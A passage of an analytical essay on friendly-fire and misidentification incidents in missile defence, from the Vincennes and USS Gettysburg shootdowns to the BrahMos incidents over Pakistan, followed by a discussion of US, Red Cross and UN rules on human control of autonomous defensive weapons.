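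Fogarty also suggested a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have read out the falling distance and others took it for the altitude, or that he may have confused the two numbers himself. The coordinator reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which is what someone would get by reading the distance in miles as an altitude in thousands of feet. He also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, which fits the same mistake. If he did mix up the numbers, the psychological explanation may still account for why nobody questioned a descent of more than 6,000 feet a minute.

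Others remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet at the time of the launch. The airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. Fogarty concluded that at least one operator had remembered this reading as an earlier one. Some of the testimony about a descent may therefore describe the airliner's fall after it was hit.

The reported speed may instead have come from another aircraft. The ship first shared the airliner's track with other ships under the number 4474, which was later changed to 4131. By 06:52, an operator who selected 4474 would have seen a different aircraft, 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. Members of the crew later reported that the airliner had been flying at 445 knots, when its real speed was about 380. Fogarty ruled out the possibility that the system itself had confused the two tracks, but someone could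 still have looked up the old number. That mistake would not explain the supposed descent, since the other aircraft was at 11,900 feet.

The senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Crowe doubted that it had been decisive, because so much else pointed to an attack. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Fogarty found that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis data. In the Patriot shootdowns, by contrast, the computer had classified a friendly aircraft as a missile.

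### Stress or screens

The inquiry's main explanation is that the people in the room were tense, distracted and in combat for the first time. A competing explanation is that the displays made the mistake easy to make, and much of the evidence for this also comes from the inquiry.

Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent, but the large screens could not show it in real time. It appeared only as a number on the small readout at each console, so an officer had to remember earlier readings to know whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The large screen also showed the airliner's 20-nautical-mile-wide corridor as a single line, slightly out of place. Rogers found the aircraft suspicious partly because it was three or four miles from the centre of the corridor. The supervisor's IFF equipment did not follow the track he had selected,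 which is probably how the F-14 report arose.

Fogarty recommended changes to the altitude display and the IFF equipment. After seeing a mock-up of the system, Crowe also wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and thought a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest.

The screen's design explains Rogers's mistake better than his air-defence adviser's. Rogers was watching the large screen, but the adviser had the correct altitude on the console in front of him. Crist criticised the adviser for not looking at it, and the adviser testified that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable. But he was also handling the ship's radio reports on both battles, because Rogers had rearranged the team for the Gulf. The officer who had taken over the usual air-defence post was inexperienced and had become little more than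 a console operator. A better screen would have helped all of them, but it could not have restored the second check that the new arrangement had weakened.

Fogarty recommended that nobody be punished. Crist still sent the adviser a letter of censure, but the Secretary of Defense ordered Crist to withdraw it on Crowe's advice.

The inquiry also asked the Navy to study how stress affects crews on ships with such complex systems. In 1990 the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its psychologists found that experienced officers usually recognise a situation as a familiar kind and respond accordingly, and seldom compare several courses of action. This is fast, but it makes the first label on a track very influential, as it was on the Vincennes. The programme trained teams to exchange information better under pressure. It also developed an experimental display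 that set out the evidence for and against each interpretation of a track. Such a display would have shown an officer who believed the track was an F-14 that its climb and civilian IFF code were evidence against this.

### Why the Gettysburg took F/A-18s for missiles

The Gettysburg ran air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and the ships around it. Air Force Times reports that the ship fired a Standard missile at each of two friendly jets between 23:25 and 23:26 GMT on 21 December (22 December in the Red Sea). The first jet, which had been refuelling others, was coming in to land. Its crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The crew of the second jet used their afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

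The attack the crew feared was real. American aircraft had struck targets in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had responded sooner than expected. A US official quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones. Commanders diverted jets meant for the strikes to hunt drones and missiles. The change surprised Captain Justin Hodges of the Gettysburg, who called his superiors to voice concern.

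The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, describes a ship that had lost most of its ways of recognising a friendly jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the most detail on the equipment. The IFF system had failed repeatedly during the deployment, sometimes displaying old replies and at other times not showing the encrypted military ones. It was not working properly on the night of the shootdown, and the people on watch did not know this. According to Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, people aboard knew about the fault but had not reported it. Both accounts can be right if the people on watch were never told.

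The second aid was Link 16, a data network through which aircraft send their positions to the ships. It had been unreliable for weeks and down for about three hours earlier that evening. Part of the fault was in the messages that aircraft send to report their identity and position. Without these messages and the IFF replies, the ship's screens showed a jet as a moving object but did not identify it.

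The Gettysburg had also reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was having problems too. The gap in coverage may have mattered a good deal, because a jet is much easier to mistake for a sea-skimming missile coming over the horizon if it appears suddenly, close to the ships and during a missile attack, than if the radar has followed it all the way home.

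The crew could have made up for some of this if they had known the plan. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes, and that members of its team did not understand when or how the jets would return. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and a shortage of tankers had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days. The watch was also changing over as the jets came back. Some of the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so when the two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", it was easy to mistake them for missiles.

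The Aviationist also writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown. This is hard to reconcile with the IFF and radar faults it describes, unless the article means that the missile and its launcher worked properly.

### Who doubted the shots

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes. Forceful backup means that sailors speak up, and keep speaking up, when they think a superior is about to make a mistake. The first doubt that Air Force Times describes came from the carrier group's legal officer, who at 23:25 noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile. Someone then called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit.

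The group's battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire after the first report of an engagement. The second missile left the Gettysburg about a minute after the first, so even a fairly quick order would have come too late to stop it. The War Zone reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The investigation also found that the admiral in charge of the group should have prevented the second shot.

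It is less clear how long Hodges had to decide, but *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (Task & Purpose, 2025) quotes the investigators' finding that people across the group had enough information and enough time to prevent the shootdown. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the crew should have known from "multiple data points" that the jets were friendly. Speed may have been one of them, since a jet slowing to land flies much more slowly than a typical anti-ship missile.

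This finding is plausible for the group, because its aircraft controllers must have known that jets were still in the air. It is harder to apply to Hodges alone, because he would have had to doubt a picture that his own team presented as complete while real missiles were incoming. The investigators acknowledged that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They added that physical and psychological factors may have impaired the sailors on watch, much as Fogarty had concluded about the Vincennes.

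### Two verdicts on prudence

The investigation concluded that Hodges's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted by Task & Purpose and The Aviationist. (The War Zone has "responsible" instead of "reasonable".) In 1988, by contrast, Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently.

The two inquiries judged prudence by different standards. Fogarty considered what Rogers's crew had told him, while the later investigators considered all the information available to Hodges and whether he could have understood and dealt with his ship's faults beforehand. Rogers might have fared worse than Hodges under that stricter standard, because Aegis had the correct altitude, speed and IFF code the whole time. Hodges might have escaped much of the blame under Fogarty's standard, since a captain whose crew reports an incoming missile has very little choice. The stricter standard seems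 more useful for preventing mistakes because it makes captains responsible for knowing what is broken before combat, but it also requires them to know a good deal when they depend on other people's reports.

The investigation blamed others as well as Hodges, finding that people at several levels could have prevented the shots. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who approved the report, wrote that he had failed to assess the group's combined risks. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times describes this as a removal, but Station HYPO and The Washington Times treat it as an ordinary change of command. The Navy has not published any punishments.

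The IFF fault affected other ships besides the Gettysburg. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the problem of getting IFF to work with other systems existed "across the board". By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, many of them in software, and had started 15 training initiatives. The repairs should reduce the number of friendly aircraft that appear as unknowns, but whether crews notice when a system fails without warning will depend more on the training.

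### Jets lost in 2026

The US has since lost jets to friendly fire in the war with Iran, reportedly from piloted aircraft. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports that three US jets were shot down by mistake in Kuwait in March 2026 and that all the pilots ejected safely. An F-16 was lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. US Central Command has preliminarily found that its pilot, who survived, ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

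The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* cites an earlier report that the other aircraft may have been a fighter. It also quotes a US official who told CNN that such near misses had been common around the strait, because aircraft have to get close to drones and missiles in flight, where "it's hard to tell what's what". Fogarty had called visual identification the only sure way to tell a friendly or civilian aircraft from a hostile one, and regretted that the Navy had too few aircraft to provide it all the time. The 2026 losses suggest that sending a pilot does not guarantee visual identification, though what the pilots who fired could see is not yet public.

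### The third jet

On both cruisers, the approval requirement worked as intended, but the captain approved the wrong shot. The Vincennes's computer had good information, but the crew reported it incorrectly. Rogers could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he usually relied on operators who were better trained to read it. On the Gettysburg, the ship's systems gave the crew a poor picture, and the crew did not know how poor it was. A second approver helps little if both approvers depend on the same report, as Less and Rogers did.

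The best reply is that people also held fire. The Gettysburg's crew targeted a third F/A-18 that night but did not shoot at it. Rogers let the airliner come ten miles closer than he had planned before firing, and in Iraq some Patriot crews refused to fire at false tracks. An automatic system whose rule classed the first two jets as targets would have classed a third that looked the same as a target too, unless a person changed the rule or stopped the system.

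Neither Air Force Times nor Task & Purpose explains why the cruiser's crew spared the third jet, so it is unclear how strongly this supports human control. Someone on board may have recognised the jet from its track, which would be good evidence that a watchful crew can correct a mistaken tactical picture. Or the crew may have stopped because they had heard by then that they were shooting at their own side. In that case the correction came from the pilots under fire, after one jet had already been lost.

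Either way, the crew needed time to change their minds. The first two shots were about a minute apart, longer than the 41 seconds a Mach 2 sea-skimmer takes to get from the horizon to the ship.

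## BrahMos missiles over Pakistan, 2022 and 2025: interception and retaliation

The captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg had to decide whether to shoot down something they thought was about to attack. When a missile crosses a border, the country it enters may also have to decide whether to strike back. Pakistan has faced both decisions because of the BrahMos, a supersonic Indian cruise missile. India launched one into Pakistan by accident in March 2022 and fired about 15 at Pakistani airbases in May 2025.

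India developed the BrahMos with Russia and can launch it from land, sea or air. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) gives its speed as about Mach 2.8. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, but it is unclear whether the BrahMos can carry one. American intelligence listed it as conventional in 2017, and India still describes it that way. ThePrint's *Trump feared India could arm BrahMos with nuclear warhead to target Pakistan*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that during the 2025 fighting American intelligence thought the missile could carry a nuclear warhead.

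### Less than seven minutes in the air

Pakistan's military described the accidental launch at a press conference the next day. According to Dawn's *Indian missile flew over 100km inside Pakistan* (2022), Pakistan's air force detected the missile at 18:43 on 9 March, 104 kilometres inside India. It was flying at 40,000 feet (about 12 kilometres), faster than Mach 2.5. The Hindu's *Supersonic projectile from India entered our airspace* adds that the missile seemed to be heading for an Indian firing range, but turned towards Pakistan after 70 to 80 kilometres. It came down near the town of Mian Channu, where it damaged property but hurt nobody.

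The flight lasted 6 minutes and 46 seconds from detection to impact, including 3 minutes and 44 seconds over Pakistan. At the reported speed, the missile would have turned toward Pakistan about a minute and a half after detection. Pakistani officers therefore had about five minutes in which they could see it approaching, far longer than a ship's crew has against a sea-skimming missile.

The military said the missile travelled 124 kilometres inside Pakistan, which implies an average speed of only about Mach 1.9 for that part of the flight and is not fully consistent with the other figures. The missile may have slowed as it fell, or flown a longer path than 124 kilometres.

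The launch site is also uncertain. Pakistan's military said it had tracked the missile from its origin near the Indian town of Sirsa, but Indian sources told Bloomberg News that it came from Ambala, further north-east. If the sources were right, Pakistan's radars missed the start of the flight. The radars very probably followed much of the rest, because the military published the times of the flight and the missile's turn a day before India admitted the launch.

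### Why Pakistan did not fire

Pakistan's military spokesman, Major General Babar Iftikhar, said Pakistan had not shot the missile down and that it fell by itself. He said the air force had taken the "required tactical actions", but did not explain what these were or why nobody fired an interceptor. There may have been no battery that was ready and close enough to the flight path. The officers may also have worried about the airliners nearby, or decided that the missile was not an attack.

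Pakistan apparently prepared to launch a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested that something was wrong, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022). The article does not specify what made the officers doubtful. An attack with a single missile that first flew towards a firing range would have been unusual, and the missile caused no explosion when it landed.

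India did nothing to help them reach that conclusion. According to Bloomberg's sources, nobody used the hotline between the two armies' commanders, and Indian air force officials were busy shutting down their missile systems to prevent another launch.

### India's explanation

On 11 March, India blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). TRT World's *India sacks officers for accidental firing of missile into Pakistan* reports that by August an inquiry had instead found that three officers departed from standard procedures, and the government had dismissed them.

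One of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in court. According to The Economic Times, the air force replied that the combat connectors were still attached to a junction box when they should have been disconnected before a convoy carrying the missiles moved off. Sharma alleged that two other officers had overridden safety messages and ignored a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. The air force rejected his account. According to NDTV, he also argued that no rule at the time specifically prohibited live weapons in simulated exercises.

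Some Pakistani strategists doubt that the 2022 launch was an accident. *The Indian missile launch in Pakistan*, from the Pakistani think tank CISS, reports a widespread view among them that India wanted to see how Pakistan would respond. The court case makes this unlikely. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos which landed in Pakistan could have led to warlike situation* reports that a government lawyer told the judges the launch had embarrassed India and could have led to war, which would be a strange admission if the launch had been a successful test of Pakistan's response. But the officers who had to judge India's intentions on 9 March 2022 had none of this evidence.

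### The strikes of May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir. Clary's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early study of the conflict, warns that an unprecedented amount of false information still obscures what happened, so the account below is provisional.

Layton (2025), in a paper published by the Australian air force, writes that Pakistan fired a Fatah-II, a rocket with a 400-kilometre range, towards Delhi. Indian air defences intercepted it over Sirsa just after midnight on 10 May. About two hours later, India attacked 11 Pakistani airbases with 15 BrahMos missiles, as well as other missiles and drones.

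Indian Defence News' *Pakistan’s Missiles Targeting Delhi Triggered India’s Deadly BrahMos Strikes In Operation Sindoor* (2026) puts the interception later, at about 1:30, so the gap may have been shorter. It also reports the Indian analyst Nitin Gokhale's view that the rocket triggered the BrahMos strikes. India must have planned an attack on 11 bases before that night, but someone still had to order it. The crew at Sirsa had to fire before the rocket passed out of reach, whereas the government could choose whether and when to strike back.

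One of the targets was Nur Khan, an airbase near Pakistan's capital. BusinessWorld reports that the base is just over a mile from the military body that plans for the use of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and that Clary thought the strike might have seemed more dangerous than India intended. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said it left his country "no option but to retaliate".

The fighting stopped that afternoon. According to Indian Defence News, Pakistan's director of military operations asked at around 9:00 to speak to his Indian counterpart, but technical problems with the hotline delayed the call until 15:30. A BrahMos could have crossed the border in a small fraction of that time.

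### The claim of 30 seconds

Two Pakistani politicians later said that their leaders had, or would have, about 30 seconds to judge whether a BrahMos carried a nuclear warhead. In June 2025 Bilawal Bhutto Zardari, a former foreign minister, told Bloomberg that Pakistan would have "about 30 seconds time to decide" from "a grainy little image". He was talking about future clashes (Arab News, *Pakistan says India’s use of nuclear-capable missiles boosts risk in future conflict*, 2025). A month later Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to the prime minister, said that the government had "just 30-45 seconds" during the strike on Nur Khan (Business Today, *'When India fired BrahMos at Nur Khan...'*, 2025).

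They almost certainly said this, but the evidence that the figure is right is much weaker. Neither man explained where it came from, and Bhutto Zardari was in Washington to argue Pakistan's case. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*, an essay on how missile speed shortens decision time, treats the 30 to 45 seconds as an unverified perception.

The figure is plausible for a missile that flies low. Over flat ground, as at sea, a Mach 3 missile would arrive about 27 seconds after coming over the radar horizon. Hills could shorten this time, and radars closer to the border could lengthen it. A missile flying as high as the one in 2022 would give much more warning. India's air chief said the strikes reached nearly 200 kilometres into Pakistan, and a BrahMos at Mach 3 and 40,000 feet takes almost four minutes to fly that far.

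However, more warning would not have told the leaders what kind of warhead the missile carried, because radar measures a missile's position and speed, which reveal little about its warhead. They would find out when it hit, so the 30 seconds matter for retaliation only if leaders believe they have to respond before impact.

CISS's *Dual-use missile systems and May 2025 crisis* recommends that the two countries separate nuclear and conventional missile roles. This would help more than a faster decision process, provided each side believed the other had done it. South Asian Voices points out that several incidents with such missiles have not led to accidental escalation, but warns against taking too much comfort from that. Bloomberg's account of the 2022 incident suggests that at least one came fairly close to escalating.

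### Stopping a missile and striking back

An interceptor must reach the missile before it hits its target, so the missile's speed limits the time available to fire. A counterstrike cannot stop the missile already in the air, so it can usually wait for an hour or a day. The argument that people are too slow therefore supports automatic interception but not automatic retaliation.

A mistaken retaliation also does far more harm than a mistaken interception. If an automatic battery had destroyed the stray BrahMos over empty country, Pakistan would have used up an interceptor and had wreckage on the ground, but the missile was going to crash anyway. If a computer had been programmed to launch a missile at India whenever a supersonic missile crossed the border from there, it would have launched one on 9 March, and India might well have fired back.

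Better sensors would not have prevented a mistaken retaliation. CISS's *Crisis by confusion* compares the accident with the night in 1983 when Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly recognised a warning of an American missile attack as a false alarm. But in 2022 a real missile had entered Pakistan from India, and the only mistake would have been to think India had fired it deliberately. Evidence that it was an accident came slowly. The missile landed without exploding, the military found from the debris that it was unarmed, and India admitted the accident two days later. A computer programmed to retaliate when the missile crossed the border would have acted before any of this was known.

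A country may have to retaliate before incoming missiles land if they might destroy its nuclear weapons or kill the leaders who would order their use, which is why the location of Nur Khan was worrying. But launching automatically would turn an accident like the one in 2022 into a war. Keeping some weapons out of reach of a first strike, and deciding in advance who takes command if the leaders die, would let a country wait to see what had hit it.

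### Airliners near the missile

Interception can also kill many civilians. In The Friday Times' *Pakistan demands explanation from India over super sonic flying object* (2022), Air Vice Marshal Tariq Zia of the Pakistani air force says that the missile crossed two active air routes, where airliners were flying between 35,000 and 42,000 feet. An automatic battery could have distinguished the missile from the airliners when it launched an interceptor, since the missile was about three times as fast. After launch, however, the interceptor's seeker could have locked on to an airliner, much as a Patriot interceptor hit Nathan White's F/A-18 in Iraq. Pakistan would then have killed perhaps two hundred people while trying to stop an unarmed missile that hurt nobody.

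Such a mistake could also cause an international crisis. According to Dawn, the missile passed close to airliners, including an Indian one, while still in Indian airspace. If a Pakistani interceptor had hit the Indian airliner, India might have treated it as an attack. So automatic interception can also start a war, but only through an error, while an automatic counterstrike can start one even when it works as designed.

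Automation wasn't necessary in this case. An officer could have used the roughly five minutes available to check the air traffic and approve or refuse the shot. For a battery with only seconds to respond, a rule could block automatic fire when an airliner is within a certain distance of the expected interception point. This rule would let some missiles through, and one with a nuclear warhead could kill far more people than were aboard the airliner.

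### The aircraft that launched it

Defence is harder to distinguish from retaliation if a system fires at the launching aircraft as well as the missile. An Indian aircraft can launch the BrahMos without leaving Indian airspace, since even the original version had a range of 290 kilometres. Shooting down the aircraft after the launch would not stop the missile. It would kill the crew in Indian airspace, and India would probably see it as a counterstrike, even if an air-defence computer gave the order. If the launch was an accident, as in 2022, intercepting the missile would have been enough, and the crew would have died unnecessarily.

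But the aircraft may be about to fire again. The pilot who attacked the Stark launched his second Exocet 70 seconds after the first, and only the second exploded. Shooting him down between the two launches would clearly have been defence.

Even so, the case for automatic fire is weaker against the aircraft than against the missile. The time available depends on when the pilot launches again, not on the missile's speed. The destroyer captains in the Red Sea reported making such decisions in 9 to 15 seconds, so 70 seconds would be enough for an alert crew, though not for one like the Stark's. Legal limits aside, a navy could therefore require a person to approve any shot at the aircraft, and let the system fire automatically at a second missile if that approval came too late.

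## The rules that allow automatic missile defence

The law of war covers automatic guns like any other weapon. It forbids attacks on civilians and requires commanders to take precautions against hitting them, but no treaty requires a person to approve each shot. Countries have therefore set their own limits. The best known are in a US directive, which treats the defence of ships and bases as a special case. The Red Cross and most governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons, and a draft from United Nations talks would cover close-in guns without banning them.

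### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then US deputy secretary of defence, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. It defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone has switched it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, notes that the new version drops the word "human" but otherwise keeps the definition. The directive defines an operator as a person, so the change means little. A Phalanx in automatic mode fits the definition.

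The directive allows such weapons, but their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new ones also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning, so the level of judgment required can differ from weapon to weapon. For a Phalanx, the human judgment could be a commander's decision to put the gun in automatic mode.

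Some defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review. In 2012 the U.S. Department of Defense allowed "human-supervised" autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as they did not select humans as targets. A time-critical attack leaves very little time to respond.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the revised exemption applies to "materiel targets", meaning equipment. The exemption now also covers the defence of drones and uncrewed robotic vehicles, and "networked" defence, which presumably includes a ship that fires using another ship's radar data. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog, as long as it defends itself only against equipment.

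### An update due in September 2026

As of March 2026, the department had not changed the directive since January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline for the update was 3 September. No new version seems to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide.

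A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in a letter that a hurried revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' use of their own judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions, partly because people often confuse operator-supervised weapons with other autonomous ones. The distinction matters for missile defence because the exemption applies only to operator-supervised weapons.

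The Pentagon has already moved towards more automation in another document. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Phalanx crews have worked in much this way for decades. But the doctrine covers how American forces choose what to attack. An attacker can usually wait while a person checks the target, so the reasons for letting a gun defend a ship by itself mostly don't apply.

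### The argument for the exemption

The conditions in the directive suggest the following argument:

1. A time-critical or saturation attack leaves too little time for a person to approve each shot.
2. The target is a munition, so destroying it kills nobody.
3. The system defends a known place, so the commander can foresee what it is likely to fire at.
4. A person supervises the system and can shut it down if it goes wrong.
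5. Therefore, a commander may let the system fire by itself.

Premise 1 is well supported for the last few seconds of a supersonic attack, but much less so for a ship's outer defence, where a crew may have 26 seconds. A false alarm leaves just as little time as a real attack. In Iraq, Echo Battery's crew saw a missile seconds away from their position when no missile existed. The lack of time explains why nobody can check the computer's judgement, but it does not show that the judgement is right. The premise supports automatic fire only if the system has proved reliable in similar conditions.

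Premise 2 depends on the system being able to recognise a munition. Phalanx classifies objects only by their movement, and the Phalanx gun on the Jarrett once fired at chaff. Even firing at a real missile may be dangerous, since stray rounds and wreckage have killed people during exercises.

Premise 3 is correct that a commander knows where the ship is, but the ship and everything around it can move after the commander authorises automatic fire. A captain may put the gun in automatic on the open sea and enter a busy strait two hours later with the same settings. Networked defence weakens the premise further, because the ship that fires may be far from the one under attack. The best reply is that prior authorisation should expire when the surroundings change, so that the captain has to renew it.

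The main objection to premise 4 is that the operator will usually be too late to stop the first burst. How serious this is depends on what the gun is firing at, because the directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires only that the operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. An operator who reacts after two seconds meets that standard if the gun is firing at chaff with no ship behind it, but may be far too late if the target is an airliner.

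### When people may be aboard the target

Premise 2 does not hold if the target may be a crewed aircraft. The other three premises can still be true, since an aircraft can attack a known place with very little warning while an operator watches. But a mistake can then kill people instead of only wasting ammunition, as happened when a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado as a missile.

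An enemy pilot is a lawful target in war, and someone could defend the exemption on that ground. But the system would then have to determine that the aircraft is an enemy, which is harder than determining that it is fast and close. A missing IFF reply is not enough evidence, as the loss of the Tornado showed.

The directive's wording doesn't settle the matter. An aircraft is equipment even with two people in it, so it seems to count as a "materiel target". The 2012 ban on selecting humans as targets also fits weapons that seek out people on the ground better than it fits air defence. If crewed aircraft do count as materiel targets, the exemption covers more than the argument for it supports. That is especially hard to justify when the weapon is defending a robotic vehicle, because it might kill a pilot to save a machine.

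A navy can make premise 2 more reliable by setting the gun to fire only at objects flying at Mach 2 or faster a few metres above the sea. Crewed aircraft do not fly that way, so the gun is very unlikely to hit one. But this rule would let through the Exocet, which flies no faster than many fighters. To stop the Exocet as well, the crew has to lower the minimum speed and protect friendly and civilian aircraft in some other way, such as keeping them away from the ship. The case for automatic fire is therefore strongest against supersonic sea-skimmers, which also leave a crew the least time to react.

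### What the Red Cross would allow

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, would limit autonomous weapons mainly by their targets. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two rules. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger or that have people as their target profile. The second would restrict all others to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

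The second rule is meant to exclude objects whose status can change. A civilian bus becomes a military target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time an autonomous weapon strikes it. A missile's status doesn't change in this way, and a close-in gun firing at one would comply with both rules.

The committee's 2021 position also recommended limiting where, for how long and on what scale armed forces use these weapons, and suggested confining them to places without civilians or civilian objects. The 2026 paper concentrates on targets, but it also supports limits on time and area in the UN draft. A gun on a warship far out at sea could meet all these conditions. In the Persian Gulf, with its airliners and merchant ships, a strict reading of the 2021 suggestion would rule out automatic mode even during a missile attack.

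Neither of the 2026 rules would protect friendly pilots. A friendly fighter is a military object by nature, and the humanitarian rules on targeting mainly protect civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Navies and armies have to prevent friendly fire through their own rules, equipment and training.

### "Meaningful human control"

Campaign groups and many governments want every weapon to remain under "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36 argues in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) that countries must not permit any weapon without it. The talks have produced no agreed definition, but participants generally use the term to mean that people understand how a weapon will behave in the circumstances, limit its targets, area and time of operation accordingly, and can intervene or switch it off.

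The UN draft has used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats the two phrases as alternatives and argues that the content matters more than the label.

The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", may require less than "control" would. A captain can exercise judgement by switching on a gun and then have no influence over what it does, whereas control suggests continuing influence. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain aims for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Ships in the same task force could therefore carry the same gun under three different standards.

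For a close-in gun, the timing of human control matters more than the wording of the rule. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors the talks, says the chair asked delegates whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target. If so, a captain who knows the gun's limits, sets its speed range and clears the area may have meaningful control over it. Otherwise, hardly any automatic gun could meet the requirement against a Mach 2 missile.

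### The UN draft

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Between 2024 and 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) met for 30 days to work out what an agreement might contain. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group.

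The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025) defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. A system still counts if a person sets the target parameters beforehand, or if it only destroys objects. Phalanx and Goalkeeper therefore meet the definition, although they usually target missiles, which carry no people. The draft leaves open whether to exclude certain types of system later.

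A weapon can fall under the draft without being prohibited. The draft prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It also asks countries to limit the types of targets, the duration and area of use, and the number of engagements. Countries are also asked to ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner" or that it can disable itself.

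A Phalanx crew could meet most of these conditions by setting the speed limits, choosing when to use automatic mode, and keeping other ships and aircraft away. A limit on the number of engagements would be harder to meet. If the gun stopped after two engagements to wait for new authorisation, the third missile in a saturation attack could get through. "Timely" also needs a definition, because an operator can hardly interrupt an engagement that lasts less than two seconds but can often prevent the next one.

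By its final session, the group was working from a revised draft. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged delegates to keep the revised paragraph on human control, including a requirement that only a human can change a weapon's target and mission parameters. A gun with fixed threat tests and limits set by its crew should meet this requirement, but a system that changed its own tests as it learned from experience would not.

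### Choosing a target or a class of targets

At the final session, held from 31 August to 4 September 2026, delegates argued over whether a weapon is still autonomous if a person has already chosen its target. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records much of the debate. Israel's delegate argued that the critical judgement has been made once a person chooses a specific target. Norway's delegate accepted an exclusion for weapons aimed at a single identified vehicle or a particular convoy on a particular road, but wanted the person to have also determined the circumstances of the attack. Belgium's delegate worried that such additions to the definition could exclude truly autonomous weapons.

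According to the United Nations transcript of the last day's meeting, the chair put on record the group's understanding that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose it was designed for. A weapon still meets the definition if someone chooses a class of targets and the system picks the individual objects within it.

Being purely defensive therefore does not exempt a close-in gun from the definition. A captain who puts it in automatic mode has chosen a class of targets, roughly "anything fast that is heading for the ship", and the gun picks the individual missile. A Standard missile fired on a captain's order at one particular track would probably fall outside the definition. Phalanx in manual mode is harder to classify, because an operator approves the target but the gun is still capable of engaging without an operator.

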